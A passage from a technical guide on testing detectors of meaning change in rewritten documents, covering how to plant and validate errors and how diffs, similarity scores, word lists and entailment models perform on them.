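The levels also mean different things in different tasks. At level 1, an answer stays true, a summary may lose a fifth of its facts, and a translation has a spelling or grammar mistake but keeps its meaning. Level 1 therefore includes both harmless edits and real changes, which makes it awkward for testing a detector of meaning change. Replacing "six months" with "several months" is a fair simplification for a casual reader, but a doctor would want to know that it was six. Somebody should check each level 1 text before testers use it as a control or count it as a planted change.

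A higher level does not always mean greater harm. On this scale, dropping the payroll condition from the handbook is an omission, so it ranks below getting a date wrong by a few years. Classifying severity by grammatical type has the same weakness. DEMETR, a translation test set that Anschütz and colleagues used, rates any replaced number as a critical error and a removed prepositional phrase as only a major one. But in the trial report, losing "with high blood pressure" would matter far more than changing 412 to 413.

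To measure severity, Sai and colleagues had 15 computer science graduates rate from 0 to 10 how far each template altered the meaning. When they split the raters at random into two groups, the groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.79. But each template received one overall rating, so changing a cricketer's birth year from 1990 to 1950 would count the same as changing it to 1989. For testing a detector, it is probably best to have readers rate each planted change with the document's purpose in mind.

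### Planting before or after the rewrite

A tester can plant a change in the original and have an assistant rewrite the altered text, or plant it in a finished rewrite. In both cases the detector compares the result with the unaltered original.

Planting the change first makes it blend in, because the assistant words the whole text itself. But the assistant may also repair it. If the altered report states that blood pressure fell further in the group taking the placebo, an assistant could easily take this for a slip and write "drug". *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) allows for such repairs. It replaces a word throughout a chat model's own reply before the model continues. Judges then record separately whether the reply comments on the odd word and whether it still answers the question correctly, since a model can answer correctly without commenting on the word.

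If the assistant silently repairs a planted change, the tester is left with a faithful rewrite labelled as changed. Suppose the assistant repairs 15 of 100 planted changes, and the detector catches 80% of the other 85 and correctly passes the repaired ones. It flags 68 rewrites, so its recall appears to be 68% rather than 80%. The assistant may also soften a change, for instance by turning "also lowers the risk" into "can also lower the risk". Somebody therefore has to check whether each planted change survived in the rewrite.

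Planting the change before the rewrite also rules out true matched pairs. An assistant will probably word its rewrites of the altered and unaltered originals differently in several places, and a detector may react to any of those differences.

Planting afterwards avoids these problems, since the two copies are identical except for the edit. Kryściński and colleagues did this, applying their meaning-changing rules to sentences they had already paraphrased. But the edit may not match the style of the text around it, so a detector could catch the change because of a clumsy phrase that it would not find in a real rewrite.

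Kryściński and colleagues also duplicated or deleted random words in both altered and unaltered examples. They did this to prepare FactCC for garbled summaries, but it also meant that a duplicated or missing word did not indicate a planted error. A tester can adapt this idea by making a third copy of the rewrite, with a harmless edit in the same place and by the same method. If the planted edit changes "may also reduce" to "also reduces", the third copy could have "may also lower". A detector that flags the third copies more often than the controls is reacting to signs of editing.

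Planting the changes afterwards is usually better for the main test. A smaller set planted beforehand can then show whether recall differs when the assistant words the change itself.

### Checking each planted item

Some edits change the words without making the intended change in meaning. FactCC's negation rule would turn "the drug may also reduce the risk" into "the drug may not also reduce the risk". A drug that may reduce the risk also may not, so both statements can be true, and the edit changes the emphasis at most. Readers should compare each altered copy with the original, claim by claim, as they do for controls, and agree on what has changed.

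As with controls, checking planted errors with a language model is not enough. Xi and colleagues checked the validity of each error with a fresh copy of the model that had written it, and this check rejected fewer than 1%. People later examined 59 of the surviving errors from each model and judged 53 of the Gemini errors (90%) and 57 of the GPT 5 errors (97%) to be real. The others only restated an assumption or drew attention to a limitation that the paper already had.

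Invalid items distort the measured recall. If a share *e* of the altered copies contains no change of meaning, then:

measured recall = true recall × (1 − *e*) + false-alarm rate × *e*

With 10% invalid items, a detector with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has a measured recall of 72.5%.

The planted change must also be the only difference between the altered copy and its control. A text diff of the two copies shows whether it is. When no exact control exists, testers need rougher filters. Anschütz and colleagues took pairs of true and false claims from an existing collection and wanted only those that differed by a negation or an antonym. They discarded pairs whose lengths differed by four or more words, or whose word overlap (the number of distinct words the two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words in either) was below 0.55. These filters would still pass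 a pair with two altered words, and they would reject many pairs in which one sentence drops a clause.

One change may need edits in several places. If the trial report also said that 206 people took the drug, changing 412 to 4,120 would make the text contradict itself, because 206 would no longer be half the total. Xi and colleagues let their models edit several passages to plant one error. They then had a model list every other passage that the error affected, so a detector would get credit for pointing to any of them.

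The altered text should also be fluent and plausible. Even replacing one virus with another can produce an implausible sentence. An example in *PlainQAFact* replaces the virus that causes Covid-19 with a canine adenovirus, which most medical readers would find odd. Readers can rate the fluency of the control and the altered copy in random order, without knowing which is which. If they consistently rate the altered copies lower, the edits need more work.

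### A detector that sees only the rewrite

A stricter check is to give a model the rewrite without the original. The model cannot compare the two texts, so if it can still tell which copies have planted changes, those copies must contain some other clue, which might be a clumsy phrase, an internal contradiction such as a dead owl recovering, or a claim that conflicts with general knowledge.

A simple version shows the model both copies from a matched pair, in random order, and asks which one somebody has altered. A model with no clue will be right about half the time. If a share *s* of the pairs contains a clue that the model always uses, and it guesses on the rest, then:

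share correct = *s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ 2

If the model picks the altered copy in 70 of 100 pairs, *s* is 0.4, so about 40 pairs contain a clue. The other 30 correct answers were lucky guesses. With only 100 pairs, a score between about 40 and 60 correct is consistent with guessing on every pair.

Xi and colleagues used a similar check as a filter. They gave the whole altered paper to a fresh copy of the model that had planted the error, told it the paper contained an error, and asked it to find the passage. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 47% of its remaining errors and GPT 5 found 53% of its own, and Xi and colleagues discarded these as too easy. Both models were also among the five that the finished test set was meant to evaluate, so each faced errors it had already missed once.

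They needed errors that a model could find from the paper alone, though with difficulty, because a peer reviewer has no clean copy to compare with. Testing a detector of meaning change has a different aim, because the detector always has the original and its recall should reflect how well it uses the original.

Testers should also avoid discarding changes just because they are easy to see beside the original. Real rewrites contain obvious changes too, and removing them would make recall look worse than it is. Judgements of ease also vary widely. In an earlier step, GPT 5 rated 81% of its own errors as too easy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rated only 16% of its own as too easy.

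If a clumsy phrase reveals the planted edit, the tester can reword it. An implausible claim is harder to fix, because real changes can also be implausible. For example, a model might suspect the copy in which the placebo beats the drug simply because most trials in the news are successes. It makes sense to keep such items and report recall on them separately.

Well-known documents are also a problem because a model may remember the original from its training. Xi and colleagues reduced this risk by using papers first posted after January 2025, which is later than most of their models' stated training cut-offs. An organisation that tests on its own unpublished documents will rarely have this problem.

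### The record and the split

Every planted item needs a record that the tester completes before running any detector. For the removed hedge it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document and pair | Trial report, pair 9 |
| Source of the rewrite | Name and version of the assistant, with its instructions |
| Type and effect | Removed hedge; strengthens a claim |
| Wording in the original | "may also lower the risk of stroke" |
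| Wording in the control | "may also reduce the risk of stroke" |
| Wording in the altered copy | "also reduces the risk of stroke" |
| Place and size | Sentence 4 of 4; three words replaced by two |
| Method of planting | Rule, person or model, with the version and the specification |
| Checks | Each reader's label and severity rating; results of the diff and the rewrite-only test |
| Set | Development or test |

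The tester should also count how many attempts fail at each step. Of the 9,154 errors that GPT 5 wrote for Xi and colleagues, only 468 (5%) passed every filter and ended up in a readable paper, compared with 1,287 of 4,025 (32%) for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When so few pass, the filters may have shaped the test set more than the original choice of changes did.

The last field separates items for development from items for the final test. A tester uses the development items to write a judge's instructions or choose a threshold, and only then runs the detector on the test items. Otherwise the detector's settings may suit those particular items, and its measured recall will be too high.

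All versions of a document belong in the same set. If the trial report with a negated finding were used for development and the version with a removed hedge for testing, the tester would be testing the detector on almost the same text used to adjust it. Collections that reuse sentences need particular care. Anschütz and colleagues assembled 68,780 pairs by matching each sentence with a negated version and a paraphrase, then adding every pair again in reverse order. They used 80% of the data for training and 10% each for evaluation and testing. Dividing such a collection purely at random would put many pairs in one set and their reversed copies in another.

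Keeping one type of change, or one method of planting, out of the development set is also worthwhile. If a judge's instructions mention hedges because the development items contained them, recall on removed hedges shows how well the judge follows a hint. Recall on a type left out of development gives a better idea of how well the judge will detect changes that nobody foresaw. Kryściński and colleagues went further and used planted errors only for training. They labelled sentences from real machine-written summaries by hand, then used 931 of them to choose between versions of FactCC and another 503 to test it.

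## Testing diffs, similarity scores and word lists

The simplest detectors match words, compare numbers or look for words on a list. Most need little enough computing to run on every rewrite, and they give the same answer each time. Before running a large test, a tester can also work through them by hand on one example, which often reveals what they will miss.

### Diffs and common subsequences

A text diff looks for the longest common subsequence of two texts, the longest series of words that both contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. It marks the other words as deleted or inserted. The trial report has 58 words and its faithful rewrite has 56. Their longest common subsequence, ignoring capitals and punctuation, has 35 words, beginning "the trial ... 412 ... 65 ... with high blood pressure". The diff marks the other 23 words of the original as deleted and the other 21 in the rewrite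 as inserted, although the meaning is the same. If a tester plants "not" before "dropped more" in the rewrite, the diff marks 22 inserted words instead of 21.

If a single marked word counts as a flag, the diff flags every altered copy and every reworded control, so its recall and false-alarm rate are both 100%. A score with a threshold might do better. ROUGE-L, which researchers designed for evaluating summaries, turns the common subsequence into a score between 0 and 1:

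score = 2 × words in the common subsequence ÷ total words in both texts

For the faithful rewrite, this is 2 × 35 ÷ (58 + 56), or 0.614. The table compares several other texts with the original report.

| Text | Words in common subsequence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original with "not" added before "fallen further" | 58 | 0.991 |
| Original with "lower" replaced by "reduce" | 57 | 0.983 |
| Faithful rewrite | 35 | 0.614 |
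| Rewrite with "not" added | 35 | 0.609 |
| Rewrite with 412 changed to 4,120 | 34 | 0.596 |
| Rewrite with "and with high blood pressure" changed to "or with high blood pressure" | 36 | 0.632 |
| Rewrite with "those on the drug" changed to "the men on the drug" | 36 | 0.626 |

Adding "not" to the original reverses the trial's main finding, but the resulting text still scores 0.991. The faithful rewrite scores 0.614, so any threshold that flags the reversal also flags the rewrite. Two of the changes planted in the rewrite raise its score. Changing "and" to "or" adds a word that matches the "or" in the original's "65 or over", and "the men" adds a match for "the".

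Word order affects this score more than negation does. The rewrite mentions the placebo before the drug, reversing the order in the original. This harmless change lowers the score by 0.053, ten times as much as adding "not" does. With the original order, the rewrite would have scored 0.667.

### Edit ratios in long documents

The imbalance grows when a rewrite moves longer passages. A common tool for measuring edits is SequenceMatcher, from the standard library of the programming language Python. It looks for matching blocks and computes:

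ratio = 2 × matching items ÷ total items in both texts

The items can be words or characters. In a staff handbook of 2,000 words, adding "not" to one sentence leaves all 2,000 original words matching, so the ratio is 4,000 ÷ 4,001, or 0.99975. If an assistant instead swaps two neighbouring sections of 200 words each, on holidays and sick leave, whose order makes no difference, only one of them can match in sequence. That leaves 1,800 matching words, so the ratio is 3,600 ÷ 4,000, or 0.90.

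The harmless swap lowers the ratio by 0.10, which is 400 times as much as the 0.00025 drop from adding "not". In a document of *N* words, a move that puts *m* words out of sequence lowers the ratio by *m* ÷ *N*, while one added word lowers it by 1 ÷ (2*N* + 1). The move therefore lowers the ratio about 2*m* times as much, whatever the document's length. A threshold strict enough to flag the "not" would also flag replacing a single word with a synonym, which gives a ratio of 0.9995.

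SequenceMatcher can also be unreliable on long documents. According to Python's documentation, if a sequence has at least 200 items, the tool treats any item whose repeats make up more than 1% of the sequence as junk. Most letters are that common in English, so comparing texts by character may miss long stretches of matching text. Peters (2010), in *Issue 2986*, quotes a fellow developer's warning that the ratio may then depend on which text comes first, and may not rise when more of the text matches. Testers can avoid the problem by setting "autojunk" to false.

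A measure that ignored word order wouldn't penalize reordering, but it would miss any change in meaning that reordering causes. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) gives the example of "The cat sat on a mat". Word-based measures typically rate "The mat sat on a cat", which has all six of the original's words, as closer to the original than "My cat sat on a rug", which has only four of them.

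### Embeddings and BERTScore

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. To compare two texts, a program computes the cosine of the angle between their vectors *u* and *v*:

cosine similarity = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (length of *u* × length of *v*)

A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Texts on the same subject tend to have similar vectors, so replacing "fallen" with "dropped" in the trial report should lower the cosine only slightly. This is the advantage over a diff, which marks any change in wording. But a statement and its negation are also about the same subject, so their vectors tend to be similar too.

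*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports similarity scores from three embedding models for pairs of phrases that differ only by negation. "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" scored 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96, while "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes" scored 0.82, 0.56 and 0.97. The effect of negation on the second model's score evidently depends heavily on the rest of the phrase.

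Negating one of two sentences can raise their similarity score. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grants that are identical except that one has "may be available" and the other has "may very well be available". Their similarity was 0.96, and it rose to 0.98 when the researchers negated one of them.

BERTScore gives each token (a word or part of a word) its own vector, which also depends on the surrounding text. It then matches each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities. "Dropped" in the trial rewrite would match "fallen" well. An added "not" has no good match, but it is only one word among many. If the rewrite's 56 words have an average best-match similarity of 0.95 and the "not" has one of 0.60, the average falls only to (56 × 0.95 + 0.60) ÷ 57, or 0.944.

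The version of BERTScore that Laban and colleagues used also processes only the first 512 tokens of a document, but most of their documents had between 2,000 and 5,000. If a tester spreads planted changes evenly through a 2,000-token document, about three quarters of them come after the cut-off and cannot affect the score.

### A similarity check in use

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested a working "drift guard", a program that checks whether a rewritten instruction still matches the original. The guard flags a rewrite if its cosine similarity to the original is below 0.60. It flagged none of the 56 edits that changed the meaning and none of the 15 faithful rewrites. The edits that changed the meaning scored between 0.832 and 0.9997. One of them changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to "Administer the study drug", and scored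 0.9608.

The guard detected nothing in 56 attempts, so its recall on edits like these is very probably below about 5%. A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem, because the faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, well inside the range of the altered ones. Frias measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of controls correctly passed. Even the best threshold for the test data reached no more than 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5.

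The guard did worse on some other edits than on negation. Frias also calculated, for each type of edit, how often a randomly chosen altered text would look more changed than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing would give 0.5. Negated instructions scored 0.43 and 0.44 in the two sets of texts. Edits that weakened "must" to "should" scored 0 and 0.125, and changed quantities and units scored 0.16 and 0.07, so these edits usually looked less changed than a faithful paraphrase did.

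### Separating wording from meaning

This happens because people can reverse a statement by changing a word or two, whereas restating it usually takes many new words. In Frias's texts, word overlap with the original was about 0.72 for reversals and about 0.06 for full rewrites. Any score that tracks wording will therefore rank the reversals as more faithful than the rewrites.

The same pattern can also make a test unfair to a detector. Frias compared lightly edited reversals with heavily reworded paraphrases, using nine embedding-model set-ups on two tasks. In 13 of the 18 combinations, every reversal scored closer to the original than every paraphrase. A tester might conclude from this that embeddings cannot represent reversals at all.

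Frias then compared four versions of each original: a reversal and a faithful version in similar wording, and one of each in very different wording. When word overlap was held roughly constant, the probability of ranking a reversal as more changed than a faithful version ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. Two models, bge and mxbai, reached between 0.79 and 0.90 when both texts kept about 72% overlap with the original, which shows that these models represent some of the difference in meaning.

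Matched pairs are still not enough to test a detector with one threshold. Both copies in a pair have nearly the same overlap, so the pair can show that planted changes lower the score. But the detector has to apply its threshold to lightly and heavily reworded documents alike, and the best threshold for the closely worded texts differed from the best one for the reworded texts by 0.11 to 0.56, depending on the model and task. A tester who reports only the average fall in score within matched pairs will probably overrate the detector.

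Frias tried to correct for the problem by giving a classifier the word overlap along with the cosine. Frias fitted the classifier on the texts from the four-way design, then tested it on the two sets of instructions from the drift-guard test. Its balanced accuracy was 0.750 on the first set and 0.533 on the second, which came from a separate writing session. The evidence is limited because Frias is the only author, each combination of task and kind of text had only ten pairs, and one person labelled them. The failure on the second set is still a good reason to test any such correction on documents from another source.

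### Training a metric to notice "not"

Developers have also tried training a metric on negations. BLEURT, a metric for generated text, is trained on human ratings. It passes two sentences through the language model BERT and predicts a quality score. In 2023, Anschütz and colleagues reported that a version called BLEURT-20 gave 0.67 to a sentence that both paraphrased and negated its original. To make a new metric, NegBLEURT, they trained a small version of BLEURT on human-rated translations and their own collection of sentence pairs, in which they labelled negated pairs 0 and paraphrases 1.

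They tested it on the planted errors in DEMETR. In the figures below, a higher value means that kind of error lowers the score more.

| Planted error | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Antonym | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Replaced number | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Removed prepositional phrase | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Misspelling | 0.06 | 0.28 |

The training worked for negations and helped with antonyms, but NegBLEURT still barely reacted to a wrong number. It reacted about three times as strongly to a misspelling, which would usually count as a harmless edit in a test of meaning change. BLEURT-20 is a larger model than the one Anschütz and colleagues trained, so the table does not isolate the effect of the training. When they left out the largest source of training pairs, the reaction to negation fell from 0.93 to 0.35, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered.

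### Parsers and the deletion test

A parser sorts a document's content into named fields, and a program compares the fields instead of the words. For the trial report, the fields might include the number of patients (412), the minimum age (65) and the length of the trial (six months). Comparing them would catch a change to 4,120 patients or six weeks, and would ignore a change in the order in which the text mentions the drug and the placebo. But somebody has to write rules that treat "aged 65 or over" and "at least 65 years old" as the same minimum age. The comparison will also miss a removed hedge unless there is a field for it.

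This approach suits documents with a fixed format. Laban and colleagues used it for the scoring programs in DELEGATE-52, their collection of 52 document types. A recipe's score depends 40% on its ingredients, 40% on its steps and 20% on its tips. Shuffling the ingredients does not change the score.

They checked each scoring program by deleting parts of a document. If the document has *N* blocks and the tester removes *K* of them, then:

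score ≤ 1 − *K* ÷ *N*

A document that has lost 3 of its 10 blocks must score 0.70 or less. The SequenceMatcher ratio would fail this test. If the blocks are equally long, the ratio is 2 × 7 ÷ (10 + 7), or 0.82, because the deletion also reduces the denominator, which is the combined length of the two versions.

Weights can cause a failure too. Suppose a recipe has 10 ingredients, 8 steps and 2 tips, each counted as one block, and the score for each part is the share that survives. If the ingredients have a weight of 0.40, losing one lowers the recipe's score by 0.40 ÷ 10, to 0.96. That is above the limit of 1 − 1 ÷ 20, or 0.95, so the programmer would have to make the scoring stricter.

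The deletion test is easy to run on any similarity score, but it tests only for lost content. A program could pass it and still miss an altered number or an added "not". A program that gave every text 0 would pass too, so testers also need texts that keep the original meaning. Laban and colleagues required every original to score exactly 1 against itself, which rules out a program that always gives 0 but doesn't test faithful rewording.

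They also inspected very low-scoring outputs and adjusted the parsers when a correct document had lost points because of its formatting. This is a sensible way to find false alarms, but it would not reveal missed changes, because a missed change leaves the score high.

### Comparing general measures with parsers

Laban and colleagues then used the parser scores to assess general-purpose measures. They selected 9,851 pairs, each with an original document and a version that a model had edited and tried to restore. They spread the sample across document types and the whole range of parser scores. They then calculated each measure's rank correlation with the parser scores, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order.

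Some pairs were too easy, because any measure can detect damage when a document has lost most of its text. Laban and colleagues reported separate results for the roughly 4,600 pairs in which the restored version was between 0.8 and 1.2 times as long as the original. On these pairs, the correlation was 0.474 for a model judge built on GPT 5.4, about 0.40 for the SequenceMatcher ratio, ROUGE-L and a local embedding model, and 0.284 for BERTScore. Laban and colleagues thought BERTScore's figure was probably low because of the 512-token limit.

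Methods with similar correlations tended to make opposite errors. The SequenceMatcher ratio and ROUGE-L tended to give low scores to documents that had changed in wording but kept their content, so as detectors they would tend to raise false alarms. Embeddings and model judges tended to give high scores to documents that looked much like the original but contained serious errors, so they would tend to miss changes. ROUGE-L and the local embedding model both correlate at about 0.40, which would be little help to an organisation choosing between them. Testing both on controls and planted changes would show which kind of error each makes.

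When detectors are scored against a parser, the parser's gaps can make a better detector look worse. Suppose a recipe parser ignores notes that an ingredient is optional. If a rewrite drops such a note and a model judge lowers its score, the judge is right, but the comparison counts the judge as wrong. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that errors in anything a parser fails to capture go undetected. A tester could look for such gaps with planted changes, for example by deleting the note and checking whether the parser's score falls.

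### Lists of cue words

Word lists are used to check for cues that similarity scores tend to miss. A cue is a word or phrase that marks a negation ("not"), a condition ("if"), a hedge ("may") or an attribution ("according to"). If the original has a cue and the matching part of the rewrite has none of the same kind, the detector flags the rewrite. In the trial report, it would flag the change from "may also reduce" to "also reduces". It would pass the change from "According to the lead investigator" to "The lead investigator said" if the list included both "according to" and "said".

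Kwon built FACTWASH around checks of this kind. It matches each stored sentence with the source sentence that shares the largest number of important words with it. When checking for hedges, it also reads the neighbouring sentences, because a writer may express doubt separately, as in "Alice has admin. Not sure though." For negation and attribution, it reads only the matching sentence. If nothing in the source matches, it reports that it could not check the text rather than passing it.

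The checks look for cues that have disappeared, such as a dropped "not". A tester who plants an extra "not" also needs a check for added cues. The checks can also miss changes that leave the cues intact. For example, the standard checks pass a change from "1.2 million dollars" to "1.2 million euros", but an optional check in FACTWASH compares quantities and flags it.

Kwon tested the lists on sentences in which other researchers had already marked the cues. The four types of cue gave quite different results:

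| Cue | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Condition | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Hedge | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Attribution | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

F1 combines the first two columns as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). All three columns measure how well the lists find cues in single sentences, not how well they detect changes of meaning. Missed cues still lead to missed changes, because a list that recognises 66% of the hedges in a set of originals cannot flag the removal of the other 34%.

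A word list may also raise false alarms when a faithful rewrite replaces one hedge with another. If the list matches the old and new hedges independently, each with a probability of 66%, it will match only the old one in about 22% of such rewrites (0.66 × 0.34) and flag them all.

Kwon argues that the cues differ because some word lists can be completed and others can't. English has a fairly small set of explicit negations but a great many ways to express doubt or name a source. To test this, Kwon searched half of the documents for missing terms and kept only those that met a rule fixed in advance. Only three new negation terms qualified, and they raised recall on the other half from 0.88 to 0.94. New terms raised recall from 0.47 to 0.66 for hedges and from 0.42 to 0.49 for attributions, so many of both still went undetected.

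No new terms qualified for the conditions list, but narrowing three existing ones raised precision from 0.55 to 0.61. For example, "subject to" often doesn't state a condition, as in "subject to change". The negation result covers only explicit cues, and a list built around "not" and "never" could easily miss "failed to drop" or "lacked any effect".

Another experiment shows that a test can mislead when its examples were also used to build the word list. Kwon wrote a set of hedged and attributed sentences that the lists did not cover, then added 40 terms to catch them. Recall on that set rose from 25% to 92%. Kwon then wrote a second set of similar sentences, and recall on it was only 14%. Three more rounds of additions, drawn from other collections, raised this to 29%.

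This result comes from a single-author preprint, and the second set had only 14 cases, so the rise from 14% to 29% was two extra cases. Kwon also wrote both sets to defeat the lists, so the lists may do better on ordinary documents. The drop from 92% to 14% is still large enough to take seriously. If possible, the people who write the hedges and attributions for a test should not see the detector's list.

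## Testing entailment models

An entailment model takes two passages, a premise and a hypothesis, and divides a probability of 1 among three labels. One label is "entailed". The others are "contradicted", which means the hypothesis must be false if the premise is true, and "neutral", which means the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. If the premise is the trial report, the model should label "The trial enrolled more than 400 patients" as entailed, "The trial enrolled 4,120 patients" as contradicted, and "Most of the patients were women" as neutral.

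Adding "not" to an entailed sentence barely changes its similarity score but should turn it into a contradicted one. *MENLI* (2022) used entailment models to score translations and summaries, and reported that they beat the best standard unsupervised metric by roughly 30% to 50% on translations with adversarial edits.

The tester has to decide which labels count as a flag. If only contradictions count, the detector will pass an invented claim that most of the patients were women, because the report doesn't mention their sex. Flagging everything the premise does not entail should catch the invention, but it will also flag any faithful paraphrase the model wrongly labels as not entailed.

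### From sentence scores to a document score

Most training data for entailment models consists of single sentences, and the models can fail on longer texts. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-sentence summary whose last sentence the article doesn't support. When a model received both texts whole, it gave a probability of 0.91 that the article entailed the summary. When it compared them one sentence at a time, it never gave a probability above 0.04 that an article sentence entailed the unsupported one.

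The SummaC method pairs every summary sentence with every article sentence, keeps the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence, and averages these probabilities. In the example they are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the score is 0.67. Without the last summary sentence, the score would be 0.985.

Averaging works much less well on long documents. Suppose a rewrite has 20 sentences, and 19 of them score 0.95 while one with a severe planted change scores 0.05. The average is 0.905, only 0.045 below the control's 0.95. In a document of 100 sentences, the same change would lower the average by 0.009. The average scores of faithful rewrites of different documents probably vary by more than that.

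The minimum is 0.05 however long the document is. But a single mistake by the model is then enough to flag a faithful rewrite, and a longer document gives it more opportunities to make one. If the model wrongly flags a share *f* of faithful sentences, and its mistakes are independent, then for a document of *n* sentences:

document false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With *f* at 1%, the document rate is 18% for 20 sentences and 63% for 100. Keeping it at 5% would require an *f* of about 0.26% for 20 sentences and 0.05% for 100. If the mistakes cluster in a few difficult documents, the document rate will be lower than the formula gives.

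Taking the minimum can wrongly flag longer texts more often, even when the entailment model makes fewer mistakes per sentence. Mujahid and colleagues used such a model to compare paraphrased summaries with the originals. It labelled 2.3% of the sentences as contradictions for science fiction stories and 1.0% for answers about computer science. The summaries of stories averaged 12.5 sentences and the answers averaged 43. If all the paraphrases were faithful and the mistakes independent, taking the minimum would flag about 25% of the stories' summaries and 35% of the answers.

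Laban and colleagues found that averaging worked better than taking the minimum, with a balanced accuracy of 72.1% versus 68.8%. However, their summaries usually had three sentences or fewer, so one bad sentence could still lower the average a lot. For longer documents, it is probably better to take the minimum and set a separate threshold for each range of lengths.

Adding up the sentences' error probabilities has the same problem with length. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used such a total to compare computer-written X-ray reports with those of physicians. Even a count of the findings in both reports, without checking whether they agreed, correlated at 0.29 with the number of errors radiologists found. Longer reports contain more errors, so a total can look informative simply because it reflects length.

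### Testing both directions

One text can entail another without the reverse being true. A forward test checks whether the original entails the rewrite, so it should catch added or strengthened claims. It takes its hypotheses from the rewrite, so it never checks claims that the rewrite omits. A reverse test checks whether the rewrite entails the original, and it should catch omitted or weakened claims.

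The trial report states that half the patients "took a new drug". If a rewrite drops "new", the forward test should pass it, because anyone who took a new drug took a drug. The reverse test should flag it, because the drug might have been an old one. Adding a qualifier, as in "took a new herbal drug", should reverse these results. The forward test should flag the addition because the new drug might not have been herbal, and the reverse test should pass it because a new herbal drug is still a new drug.

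Negation reverses the pattern. Suppose the rewrite changes the report's statement that the other patients "did not take a new drug" to "did not take a drug". Dropping "new" makes the claim stronger, since these patients might have taken an old drug, so the forward test should flag it. Adding "herbal" to the negated sentence weakens it, and only the reverse test should flag that. Conditions can have the same effect as negation, so the forward test should flag the removal of the payroll condition from the staff handbook.

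The table applies both tests to the eleven planted changes in the trial rewrite.

| Planted change | Forward test | Reverse test | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation: "had not dropped more" | Flag | Flag | The two findings contradict each other |
| Altered number: 4,120 | Flag | Flag | The two totals contradict each other |
| Altered unit: "six weeks" | Flag | Flag | A result at one time does not settle the result at another |
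| Swapped entity: "those on the placebo" | Flag | Flag | The two findings contradict each other |
| "And" changed to "or" | Pass | Flag | Meeting both conditions entails meeting at least one |
| Dropped clause about the placebo | Pass | Flag | The remaining claim is still true |
| Dropped qualifier: "average" | Flag | Pass | The claim now seems to cover every patient |
| Added qualifier: "the men on the drug" | Flag | Flag | A group's average does not settle the men's average, or the reverse |
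| Removed hedge: "also reduces" | Flag | Pass | "Reduces" entails "may reduce" |
| Removed attribution | Flag | Flag | The investigator may be wrong, and the claim alone does not show who made it |
| Altered time scope: "for the first month" | Pass | Flag | Taking the drug throughout includes the first month |

Some of these answers depend on how people read the sentence. Many readers would take "for the first month" to mean only the first month, in which case the forward test should flag it too. The added qualifier shows that a narrower claim is not always logically weaker, since average blood pressure could have fallen further in the drug group as a whole but not among the men.

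A detector that uses both tests should take the lower score, since averaging a forward score of 0.95 with a reverse score of 0.05 gives an unremarkable 0.50. *BiCon-Gate* (2026) describes a strict system that rewrites informal claims before fact-checking them. The system accepts a rewrite only if the entailment and contradiction scores in both directions and a similarity score are satisfactory. Otherwise, it keeps the original. Running both tests roughly doubles the number of sentences that can cause a false alarm, and a framing shift such as "only 412 participants" may still pass in both directions.

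Testers also need to check whether a deleted claim appears elsewhere in the document. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of planted edits in clinical notes, distinguishes between deleting every statement of a fact and deleting only the main one. The reverse test, which checks whether the edited document entails the original, should flag only the complete deletion, because otherwise a remaining statement still entails the deleted one.

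### BUMP

The most detailed early test of these methods with planted changes was BUMP, which Ma and colleagues published in 2022. They paid people online to edit existing summaries of news articles, introducing one error each time with as small a change as possible. They assigned the type of error for 693 pairs of original and edited summaries, built from 100 summaries, and let the writers introduce any error for another 196 pairs, built from a different 100.

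They sorted the errors by what the edit made wrong: the action or state (a predicate error), the person or thing involved (an entity error), the time, duration or place (a circumstance error), or what a pronoun or similar expression refers to (a coreference error). They divided each of the first three into intrinsic errors, which use information from the article, and extrinsic errors, which bring in something new, for seven types in all. In one intrinsic error, the writer changed the value of a drug seizure from $105 million to $250 million, taking the number from the weight of the cocaine, nearly 250 kilograms.

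Ma and colleagues scored both summaries in each pair against the article with 12 metrics. They measured consistency, the share of pairs in which the altered summary scored lower than its partner. They also measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered summary scores lower than a randomly chosen unaltered one from any pair. Guessing gives 50% on both. These are the results for the 693 pairs with an assigned type:

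| Metric | Method | Consistency | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | Probability of the summary given the article | 91.9% | 60.1% |
| CoCo | Fall in that probability when relevant text is missing | 90.8% | 56.4% |
| DAE | Entailment of grammatical relations | 87.9% | 63.7% |
| QAFactEval | Questions and answers | 84.0% | 71.5% |
| BERTScore | Word vectors | 81.4% | 55.0% |
| QuestEval | Questions and answers | 78.6% | 62.0% |
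| BLEURT | Trained on human ratings | 74.5% | 55.1% |
| SummaC | Entailment of sentences | 68.4% | 55.9% |
| ROUGE-2 | Word overlap | 67.2% | 53.2% |
| BLEU | Word overlap | 66.1% | 50.6% |
| Q² | Questions and answers | 65.7% | 64.2% |
| FactCC | Classifier trained on planted errors | 59.5% | 57.2% |

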